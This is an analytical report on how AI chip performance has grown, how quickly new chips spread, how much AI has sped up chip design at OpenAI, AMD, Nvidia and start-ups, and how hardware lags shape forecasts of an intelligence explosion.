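The largest machines have relied more on better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the peak speed of the leading clusters grew 2.5x a year over several years, and attributes this equally to more chips and better chips, at 1.6x each. The growth in chip sales is also 2.5x, but this is a coincidence.

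For individual training runs, the length of the run is a third factor. IAPS cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the total growth at 4x to 5x a year since 2010. At 4.5x, that split means about 1.8x a year from more chips, 1.5x from better chips and 1.6x from longer runs. Developers can't keep extending runs at that rate for long, because a model trained for two years would be outdated by the time it was finished.

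Buying more chips has limits too, because it depends on factories for packaging and memory, which Epoch AI identified as the bottlenecks of 2025.

### Where the gain per chip came from

Nvidia's published specifications show what changed between its main AI chips:

| | P100 (2016) | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billion) | 15 | 21 | 54 | 80 | 208 |
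| Peak 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | 21 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8 |

The B200, a Blackwell chip, does about 106 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the P100. It can also do four times as many operations on 4-bit numbers, for a total gain of about 420 times. That gain breaks down roughly as follows:

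2.6 (silicon area) × 5.2 (transistor density) × 7.8 (operations per transistor) × 4 (shorter numbers) ≈ 420

Newer chips are faster partly because they use more silicon. The P100 was a single die of 610 square millimetres. The B200 has two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia can add more silicon by joining more dies in one package, but twice the silicon costs about twice as much to make, so this does little for performance per dollar.

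Nvidia increased transistor density by moving from a 16nm process to one in TSMC's 5nm family. Further gains will be smaller if density keeps growing as slowly as it did when TSMC introduced its N2 process.

Most of the gain in operations per transistor came in a single step in 2017, when the V100 introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. Performance per transistor rose 4.3-fold in a year, then less than doubled over the next seven years. Designers can still improve these circuits, but the gain from introducing them happens only once.

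Halving the number of bits in each number a chip processes roughly doubles its speed, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. Buyers also don't get the full gain right away, because past formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Many models still don't use 4-bit arithmetic, and for them the B200's improvement is closer to 200-fold than 420-fold.

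Power and memory aren't separate factors because neither increases peak arithmetic speed by itself. Without the rise from 300 to 1,000 watts, the chip couldn't run so many circuits at full speed. But a company whose data centre has a fixed power supply gains only from the improvement per watt, which is 32-fold for 16-bit arithmetic.

Tensor Cores and 4-bit numbers together multiplied peak performance by about 17, which is nearly half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Without them, peak performance would have grown about 1.5x a year between the P100 and the B200 instead of 2.1x. This is a reason for caution about extending the past trend, but it doesn't prove that growth will slow. Few forecasters in 2016 would have predicted Tensor Cores or 4-bit arithmetic, and there may be other improvements that forecasters don't foresee today.

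Measures of peak arithmetic also leave out some progress. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.0x to 4.5x a year, considerably faster than their computing power. This matters a lot to companies that serve models to users, because memory often limits text generation. Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. He found that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. For running agents, better hardware therefore contributed much more than growth in H100-equivalents shows.

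### How fast new chips change the installed base

Growth in sales also determines how quickly a new generation matters. Suppose companies buy g times as much computing power each year as the year before, and every chip lasts L years. Then

share of capacity under one year old = (1 − 1/g) ÷ (1 − 1/g^L)

Without growth, the share is simply 1/L. For chips that last five years:

| Growth in sales per year | Capacity under one year old | Capacity under two years old |
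|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5x | 38% | 64% |
| 2.5x | 61% | 85% |
| 3x | 67% | 89% |

With capacity growing 2.5x a year, the assumed chip lifetime hardly matters, because old chips are a small part of the total. Even if chips lasted forever, 60% of capacity would be under a year old. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals for the same reason.

A recently sold chip can have an old design, so new designs spread through the installed base somewhat more slowly than new chips do. Blackwell accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. After those five quarters of sales, it provided about 48% of the world's AI computing power, measured by adding up what suppliers had shipped each quarter since the start of 2023.

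New designs spread this quickly because sales are growing rapidly. If sales had been flat and Blackwell had taken the same shares of them, it would have made up only about 14% of a five-year stock after the same five quarters. A slump in spending would therefore reduce the number of chips and also delay the effect of new designs.

#### How long would a new on-chip feature take to spread?

Policy researchers have proposed security features that would let governments check how companies use AI chips. A common estimate is that such a feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) attributes both numbers to *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS's summary of the report gives the development time but not the four years for deployment.

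The development estimate covers only security strong enough to reveal or resist physical tampering, and it assumes leading chip firms work seriously on the problem. CNAS thought simpler measures could reach existing chips through firmware updates. By contrast, the forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes the report's estimate as four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips, and adds its own estimate of three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres.

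We can use the turnover formula to check the four-year figure for deployment. Suppose every chip sold after a certain date has the feature. If sales grow 2.5x a year, chips with the feature would make up 60% of capacity after one year, 84% after two and 97% after four. If sales are flat and chips last five years, they would make up 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after four. Four years is therefore too long an estimate for the feature to reach most capacity during a boom, but about right in a flat market.

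A regulator may not be satisfied with 97%, though. At 2.5x a year, total capacity grows 39-fold in four years. If nobody retired the old chips, the remaining 3% would equal all the AI computing power that existed when the rule took effect. The calculation also assumes that every chip company adds the feature on the same day, but next year's chips are already close to tape-out, and a Chinese company such as Huawei might not add it at all.

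### Hardware gains beside software gains

Software efficiency has probably improved faster than performance per dollar. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models, based on a statistical model fitted to more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval of five to 14 months), an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x).

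Other estimates of software progress run from about 3x to 6x a year, and some are higher. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x. If software improves 2.8x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and performance per dollar grows 1.49x, the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. Software accounts for about 72% of that improvement.

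The estimates vary so much partly because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Measurements of success on mathematics or programming problems also include gains from better training data and the extra training that follows the main run. Estimates based on prices are higher still. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. But falling prices also reflect cheaper hardware, competition and small models trained on the outputs of large ones, so they don't measure training efficiency.

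#### Does software progress depend on scale?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the earlier formula for gains that grow with compute, casts doubt on the usual way of separating software from hardware. It started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers then removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5x a year.

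The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage grew as compute increased. By extrapolating to the size of leading models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a small training run by a factor of two, and this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. If a company's training runs grow 4.5x a year, its measured software efficiency rises by about 1.6x a year even if its researchers discover nothing new, because the same method saves more compute as the company uses more hardware.

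The finding supports only limited conclusions. A large gain that appears only at large scale is still a real gain for the companies training the largest models, which are the ones forecasters usually care about. The result also depends heavily on one transition and on extrapolating from small LSTMs to sizes at which nobody trains them. The study mainly covers model design and training methods up to 2023, with little on better data or the reasoning training that has driven much of the progress since.

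Software for small models can also improve quickly. In a public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy fastest on eight H100s. They cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes by May 2025, a more than 15-fold gain with no new hardware and no increase in scale. Some of that gain came from using the chips more fully, and the contestants could tune everything to one target, so companies shouldn't expect the same gain on a large model.

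The finding mainly undermines forecasts that change the rate of hardware progress but keep the rate of software progress fixed. Researchers measured software gains of roughly 3x a year while training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year. If compute grew more slowly, part of the software gain would probably shrink too, though it isn't yet clear how much.

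## Can AI shorten the chip cycle?

AI has made some chip design tasks much faster and has improved circuits in chips that companies are already manufacturing, but nobody has yet shown that it gets a chip into large-scale use sooner. Speeding up a task, improving a circuit, completing a design and reaching large-scale use sooner are different achievements, and good evidence for one can be weak evidence for another. Companies tend to present all of these results as proof that AI speeds up chip development.

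### Better circuits at OpenAI and AMD

In November 2026, OpenAI explained how its models had improved two parts of its Jalapeño chip: the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once, and the matrix unit, which multiplies matrices. The models proposed new versions of adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. They also changed how calculations are split between clock cycles, so that circuits could share hardware and store fewer intermediate results. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

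OpenAI's team estimates that the models' changes together shrank the vector unit's standard-cell area by about 13% and the matrix unit's by 10%. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, from which design software assembles most of a chip's logic. OpenAI calls the changes "silicon proven" because they worked in the manufactured chips during bring-up. That is good evidence that the circuits are correct, but the savings are still estimates. In August, Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI claimed savings of 8% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit. OpenAI didn't explain in its later post why the vector unit's figure rose to 13%.

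The saving for the whole chip must be smaller. If arithmetic took up 39% of Jalapeño, as it did on Google's second TPU, shrinking all of it by 10% to 13% would free about 4% to 5% of the chip.

These changes probably improved Jalapeño rather than bringing it out sooner. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that human experts could have found the same improvements in about a month, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*. A team with a fixed tape-out date might well have taped out without them. OpenAI wrote in August that AI helped fit more computing performance into the chip "on schedule".

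OpenAI then tried the same approach on AMD's chips. Its model rewrote parts of the RTL for AMD's flagship GPU, and Synopsys tools checked that each new circuit behaved like the old one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in PPA, a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing and saved others for later chips. AMD also verified single-digit gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU, although *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026) notes that it gave no figures for individual blocks.

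The 14% is the best result, and it applies to circuit blocks, which may be a small part of the chip, so it doesn't mean that AMD's next GPU will be 14% faster. If a block uses a tenth of a chip's power and the new version needs 14% less, the whole chip saves only 1.4%. A PPA gain can also consist mostly of lower power or smaller area, and OpenAI hasn't said how it combined power, performance and area. Even a faster arithmetic block won't speed up a task limited by memory access.

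OpenAI describes the AMD work as "roughly a year of progress achieved in less than 5 months", or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. It doesn't define a year of progress, but it probably means a year of refining the circuits within an existing architecture. It can't mean everything that makes AI chips better, because at Epoch AI's trend of 1.6x a year, performance per chip rises 14% in little more than three months.

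AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than OpenAI's percentages, since a faulty circuit could force AMD to do a respin. But other companies will find it hard to repeat the result. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether it used its standard models.

### A test on two small processors

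To compare models, OpenAI also had them work on two open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are tiny next to an AI chip. Ibex, for example, is the embedded processor in the OpenTitan security chip. In one task, each model had to make an existing processor faster, starting from its RTL. In the other, it had to design a new processor from written requirements.

OpenAI measured speed as

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

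A design change can improve either instructions per cycle or clock speed while harming the other. For example, a processor that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 500 MHz runs 250 million instructions per second. If a redesign completes 0.8 per cycle but can only run at 400 MHz, it runs 320 million per second, a gain of 28%.

A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. For the other designs, OpenAI averaged the instructions per cycle over programs the models hadn't seen and multiplied the result by an estimated maximum clock speed. The fastest design OpenAI observed for each processor got a score of 1.0.

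The full test included 9,881 runs with different token budgets. At about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on average with both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models scored higher when designing a processor from scratch than when trying to improve the existing one.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a new design could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the test would be more realistic if it required those features, set a tighter limit on area and checked timing after physical synthesis. The test allowed designs up to sixteen times the original area, which no chip company would accept for a modest gain in speed.

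The averages also combine quality with reliability. A model whose designs always score 0.6 gets the same average as one that produces a perfect design 60% of the time and a broken one otherwise. The second model would be more useful to a company that can check every design and keep the best. The test shows that newer models are better at designing small processors, but not how much time they would save on a large chip.

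### Nvidia's cell library

Nvidia reports a much larger gain in speed on a single task. When it moves to a new process, it has to adapt its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to the new design rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, chief scientist William Dally said that this used to take eight engineers about ten months, or 80 months of work. A reinforcement learning system called NB-Cell now does it overnight on a single GPU. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a score as its guide.)

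Nvidia's GPUs don't necessarily arrive ten months sooner as a result, because architects can choose the chip's main features and engineers can write and test its RTL while others prepare the cells. NB-Cell could save months if physical design used to wait for the cells. Otherwise, it saves a lot of labour but no calendar time. Dally gave no figure for the whole project.

Dally also said that another reinforcement learning system finds "totally bizarre" circuits that are 20% or 30% better than human designs. Nvidia uses language models trained on its internal documents to answer junior engineers' questions, which leaves senior engineers more time for their own work. But Dally said verification still holds up the other stages, and he thinks AI is a long way from designing a chip without people.

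### The dispute over Google's chip placement

In 2021, Google researchers claimed in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could plan a chip's layout in under six hours, matching or beating human experts. Other researchers still dispute this.

The task is macro placement, or deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays. Google's program, later named AlphaChip, divides the chip into a grid and places the blocks one at a time. After the last block, other software positions the smaller circuits. AlphaChip then gets a score based on the estimated wire length, how densely the circuits are packed and how crowded the wiring is. Over many attempts, it learns placements that improve the score.

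Critics said that simulated annealing, a much older method, does better. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. A 2022 study inside Google found that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion. *Nature* then alerted readers that the AlphaChip paper's performance claims "have been called into question" (AIwire, 2023) and withdrew a commentary it had published on the paper.

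Google defended the work mainly by pointing to its use of AlphaChip in real products. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) includes a statement from two of the paper's lead researchers that Google had used the method in production for several generations of TPU. DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that Google has since used it for its Axion CPUs. It also notes that one leading critic, Igor Markov, works for Synopsys, a competitor.

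Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, argued that the critics hadn't run the method as published. The San Diego researchers answered with a new round of experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have revised since November 2025, respond to most of the objections directly:

| Objection from Google's researchers | Change in the new experiments |
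|---|---|
| The critics didn't train AlphaChip on other chips first | They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also tried pre-training their own |
| They used too little computing power | They ran 256 data-collection jobs instead of 26 |
| They may have stopped training too early | They doubled the number of training rounds from 200 to 400 |
| They tested old 45nm and 12nm processes | They added 7nm test cases |

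Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip, with far less computing power. Cheng and colleagues have also improved their version of annealing, which now scores up to 26% better than before in the same time.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the 2021 claims, so they excluded a newer version of AlphaChip that uses a separate placement program for some of the work. Google's researchers could still object to this omission, and the study doesn't show how good Google's current internal tool is. But Google could show that itself. Communications of the ACM quotes another critic, Patrick Madden, who says that if AlphaChip works, "Google could run the benchmarks themselves". As of November 2025, Google still hadn't fully released the data and code behind the original paper.

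The public evidence favours the critics on the claim that AlphaChip is better than older methods. Google has used it in several products, which shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but another tool might still produce better ones. Researchers also don't seem to regard the problem as solved, since an April 2026 paper is titled *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*

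The dispute matters less to the length of the chip cycle than its prominence suggests. Macro placement is only one part of physical design, which took two months in *Epiphany-V*, and companies already had software to help with placement.

### Start-ups that claim complete designs in days

Several start-ups say that their AI systems can design a whole processor. Verkor makes the most extreme claim, that its system, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word description into a finished layout in 12 hours. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the processor, VerCore, should run at 1.48 GHz and perform about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. Verkor has only simulated it, using an academic model of a 7nm process rather than a real factory's design kit.

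Verkor's engineers acknowledge that VerCore would need more work before anyone could manufacture it. Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* describes two of the weaknesses of the AI that designed it. The AI sometimes treated RTL as instructions that run one after another, although circuits all work at the same time, and it didn't optimise the design unless told to.

Architect Labs claims that its AI system designed and fully verified Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones, in under two weeks. Two human architects wrote the specification first. Redwood runs only on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. This shows that its logic can run a small language model, but not how fast or efficient a manufactured chip would be.

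Architect Labs nevertheless claims that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson. On the FPGA, Redwood produced 12.1 tokens per second at 250 MHz, while a Jetson Orin Nano produced 28 at 1,020 MHz, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026). The company predicts 49 tokens per second for a version made on an 8nm-class process. If token output rises in proportion to clock speed, Redwood would have to run at about 1,010 MHz to reach that rate, four times its clock speed on the FPGA. Nobody has completed the physical design that would show whether it can.

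Such predictions can change a lot, as they did for the company's next project, a processor called Frostbite. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite reached 800 MHz in an early estimate but only 500 MHz in the final layout. The system's first power estimates were off by up to almost 250%. Architect Labs now claims that Frostbite, which exists only in simulation, has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core, which the company won't name. The claimed figure is 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that weren't used to tune the design.

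Cognichip claims that the AI tools it sells to chip companies cut design from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. The company says it has worked on more than 40 customer projects, so evidence from manufactured chips may follow.

These claims may all be true. Small processors are well understood, with many public examples, so AI may well design them in days. But a design can pass its tests and still fail once manufactured, and *QiMeng* (2025), a paper on automated processor design, warns that earlier systems checked their circuits on too few cases for industrial manufacture. Redwood's blocks reached 95% test coverage, and the remaining 5% may include the unusual cases where serious bugs tend to survive.

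### How much time could faster design save?

Gene Amdahl, whose wafer-scale chip failed in the 1980s, is better known for a formula that shows how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part takes, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. Jalapeño's nine months from initial design to tape-out are 21% of its 42-month calendar. Doing that work twice as fast would make the whole project only 1 ÷ (0.79 + 0.21 ÷ 2) = 1.12 times as fast. Even if s were infinite, the project would be only 1.27 times as fast.

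| Change to the Jalapeño calendar | Months to high volume | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | None |
| Halve the nine design months | 37.5 | 11% |
| Remove the nine design months | 33 | 21% |
| Remove all 16 months before tape-out | 26 | 38% |
| Also halve the eight months of bring-up, qualification and early software work | 22 | 48% |

The calculation starts from Jalapeño, a project that already used AI. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says the work that took nine months on Jalapeño used to take 18 months to two years. If AI accounted for the whole difference, it saved nine to 15 months of the 51 to 57 that Jalapeño would otherwise have taken to reach high volume, or 18% to 26%.

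That is an upper limit, because Ho also credits a very talented team. The engineers avoided difficult technologies such as 3D stacking and optical links inside the package, and used standard EDA tools for the final checks. Shan and colleagues believe AI sped up the design, but they also mention heavy spending and pragmatic decisions. Engineers had also developed some simple chips, such as Epiphany-V and Google's first TPU, quickly before these models existed. Ho won't promise that the next chip will take nine months, only that it will go faster than it would without AI.

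Faster design would also let architects choose a chip's features later, a benefit that Amdahl's formula understates. In the earlier example of a company that launches a chip every year, architects fixed the main features 18 months before tape-out, and a new idea took 36 months on average to go on sale. If AI halved those 18 months and the architects used the time saved to decide later, the average wait would fall to 27 months. The chips would suit current AI models better, although manufacturing each one would take as long as before.

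Some engineers expect much larger savings. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Shibo Chen (2026), an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, thinks development could take a third as long as it does now, with many projects finished in six to nine months. Chen reports that design problems that once took weeks or a quarter to fix now often take days. But at 5nm, one trip through the factory takes four to five and a half months. That leaves between two weeks and five months for design, verification and testing, and a major respin would use up most or all of that time. Six to nine months is more believable as the time to tape-out, or for a simple chip that reuses an earlier design.

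In *AI tools*, Zalcberg gives four reasons why AI has helped chip designers less than programmers. Companies keep their chip design code (RTL) secret, so there is little to train models on. GitHub, the main public store of code, labels fewer than 7,000 of its 518 million projects as written in either of the two most common chip design languages. Feedback is also slow, because a chip simulation may run overnight while a software test takes seconds. The third reason is that mistakes cost far more in chip design, and the fourth is that most design tools are closed products that models have little information about.

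Companies are already working on some of the problems Zalcberg described in March 2026. In September, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate Synopsys's design tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. That could help with the closed tools and the lack of examples, but it won't make simulations run faster.

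### Could AI also speed up the other stages?

Verification takes about half of project time, so speeding it up would help more than speeding up any other stage before tape-out. In July, Synopsys (2026) reported initial results in which an AI system for finding and fixing bugs cut debugging time by up to 40%. If debugging takes half of verification time, a 40% cut would shorten verification by 20%. In January, Synopsys (2026) claimed a larger effect at AMD, where time to sign-off, the final approval before tape-out, fell by half. Synopsys sells these tools, and changes in time to sign-off depend heavily on which projects are compared.

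Industry-wide figures don't show such an improvement yet. Synopsys has sold an AI tool for optimising designs since 2020, but first-silicon success has fallen since then in the Siemens surveys, and most projects still run late. Chips have also become more complex, so AI may have prevented an even worse result. But if AI had already halved most companies' schedules, fewer projects would probably be late.

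AI can also help with some kinds of verification more easily than others. When a model rewrites an AMD circuit, software can compare the new version with the old one. A new design has no old version to compare against, so engineers still have to work out what correct behaviour is.

The evidence that AI can speed up work is better for bring-up and chip software. OpenAI says its models helped with Jalapeño's bring-up, and after only three months in the laboratory the chip ran large models well. AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Nvidia's Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño, but by August Nvidia had published only early results. Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that Rubin's software was less mature, though Nvidia may simply have chosen to publish less. If chip supply limits the 2027 ramp, faster software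 work can't make Jalapeño available in high volume much sooner.

Better yields and new processes would matter more in the long run, because they take the longest to achieve. All the results above concern design and software, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do in a factory. Synopsys has announced an AI agent for manufacturing but did not expect to release it until late 2026. In principle, AI could help engineers learn more from each wafer. Suppose a process needs 16 full rounds of experiments, one after another, at four a year. If better analysis cut the number to ten, development would take two and a half years instead of four. No published result shows a saving of that size, and each round would still take 10 to 16 weeks.

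AI might instead let companies develop more chips at once. If each project needs fewer engineers, a company could run more projects and make chips for narrower purposes. Synopsys says AMD's engineers explored 25% more design options, which is a modest start. But each additional chip design needs its own masks, wafers and testing. Ho doubts OpenAI will do such fast projects back to back, because a 2% improvement doesn't justify replacing a fleet of chips.

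The evidence best supports the possibility that AI improves each generation without making it arrive sooner. Jalapeño's smaller circuits work in silicon, and AMD is manufacturing some of the changes that OpenAI's model proposed. These gains could become substantial. TSMC's N2 process, which arrived three years after N3, offers 10% to 15% more speed at the same power, while OpenAI claims gains of up to 14% on AMD's best blocks after less than five months. The two figures measure different things, and N2 improves the whole chip. AMD could combine both kinds of improvement, since better circuits don't depend on a new process.

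## Could AI advance rapidly before better chips arrive?

AI could advance rapidly on existing chips if AI systems learn to do most AI research and that research doesn't need ever more computing power. Developers can train a leading model in about three months, so a dozen rounds of software improvement would fit into the three years it takes to produce a new chip. Researchers disagree about whether those rounds would get faster or slower if the stock of chips stayed the same. Estimates from September 2026 suggest that AI's contribution to its own software is growing but isn't yet large enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

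### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, splits this idea into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and ways of using finished models. In the chip technology loop, they take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build factories and make more chips.

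| Loop | Main lag | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

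Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% for all three. These are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The "many months" estimate for chip technology fits the period after tape-out, such as the ten months Rubin took to reach first production shipments. A new chip can go from initial design to shipment in that time only if AI has already made the design work before tape-out very fast.

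Suppose a company runs AI systems as researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, because the same chips can then run more than twice as many researchers. Forethought's central estimate is that doubling the effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, enough to run 2.3 times as many researchers. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. At 0.4, the chips could run only 1.3 times as many researchers, and progress would slow down.

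The historical record is better for chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of investment. In those decades, though, manufacturers could shrink transistors much faster than they can now. Forethought expects lower returns in future, but still more than one doubling of output for each doubling of effort.

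The figures for room to grow are even less certain. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 operations to train. It estimates that a person learns with about 10^24, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement. It then guesses that software could become ten million times more efficient than the human brain. If efficiency tripled every year, which is close to recent estimates of software progress, the combined trillionfold gain would take about 25 years, so even a much smaller limit wouldn't stop progress soon.

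Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, AI progress accelerates only once all three loops are running. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as robots build more factories.
- In the bumpy scenario, AI improves software about a thousandfold in a quick burst. Progress then slows until better chips, or many more of them, arrive.
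- In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months. The resulting AI then shortens the lags in chip design and construction before software progress runs out.

The hardware lag largely determines when the most capable AI arrives in the gradual and bumpy scenarios, but not in the rapid one. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes a similar split among forecasters. Those who think software matters most tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and they expect an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months. Those who think chips and robots matter most are typically economists, and they expect a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years.

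### Does the slowest step set the pace?

Different kinds of work in the chip technology loop have very different lags. A factory can often start making a new chip design immediately because it already has the equipment. When ASML improves its lithography machines, it has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them before they can print any chips. Basic materials science can take longer still to reach a product. Lags also vary within chip production, where assembling the final parts of a factory takes less time than making the machines that make parts for lithography machines.

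Forethought thinks each loop can move faster than its slowest part. It argues that AI will automate the quickest steps first, and that the resulting progress will help engineers shorten the slower ones. The slowest steps may also contribute little to total progress. Forethought thinks chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress in chips than basic materials science does.

New manufacturing processes have recently supplied only a modest part of the yearly gain in AI chips' energy efficiency. This supports the argument about contributions, at least for the next few years. But as quick gains such as shorter number formats run out, slower ones such as new manufacturing processes will account for more of the remaining improvement.

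It is harder to judge how far AI could shorten the slow steps. Better scheduling could cut the time wafers spend waiting in a factory, but faster processing would require new equipment, which takes years to develop and install.

### What a lag does to growth

A simple model shows how much a lag matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let C be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI improves itself at a rate proportional to C, but that each improvement takes L years to arrive:

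dC/dt = k × C(t − L)

Here k is the strength of the feedback. If C grows steadily at a rate g, then the AI that produced today's improvements was smaller than today's AI by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

g = k × e^(−gL)

With k = 1 per year, the solutions are:

| Lag | Growth rate g per year | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.7x | 8 months |
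| 0.25 years | 0.82 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.5x | 20 months |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 1.4x | 24 months |

Making the lag 12 times as long, from three months to three years, cuts the growth rate by a little over half, from 0.82 to 0.35. Growth continues because the improvements still arrive, and each batch comes from more capable AI than the last. Slower growth also partly offsets the lag, because the AI of three years ago is 35% as capable as today's at the lower rate, compared with less than 9% at the higher one.

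In the model, the faster of two feedback loops can also account for most of the growth. Suppose half of the feedback strength goes through software with a lag of three months and half through chips with a lag of three years. The software loop alone would grow at 0.45 a year and the chip loop alone at 0.24. Together they grow at 0.54 a year, which is 0.09 more than software alone.

The model leaves out a lot:

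- It keeps k constant, although discoveries may get harder to find and AI may take over more of the research.
- It treats the lag as fixed, although AI might shorten it.
- It gives the steady growth rate and ignores the start. If AI took over chip design today and the lag were three years, computing power wouldn't benefit at all for three years.
- It adds software and hardware gains together, although in effective compute they multiply.
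- It can't produce accelerating growth in the long run, because the feedback is only proportional to C. If feedback rose faster than C, the model without a lag would reach infinity in finite time. A fixed lag prevents that, because the AI doing the work is always the finite AI of L years ago, but growth would still speed up.

The model also assumes that AI is the only input AI research needs. The main dispute about software is whether this assumption is close enough to the truth.

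### Can software research race ahead on fixed hardware?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Sceptics argue that a company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no new chips would soon have more experiments than it could run. It could choose its experiments better and waste less computing power on each, but those savings would eventually run out. Meanwhile, new ideas would get harder to find and need more experiments.

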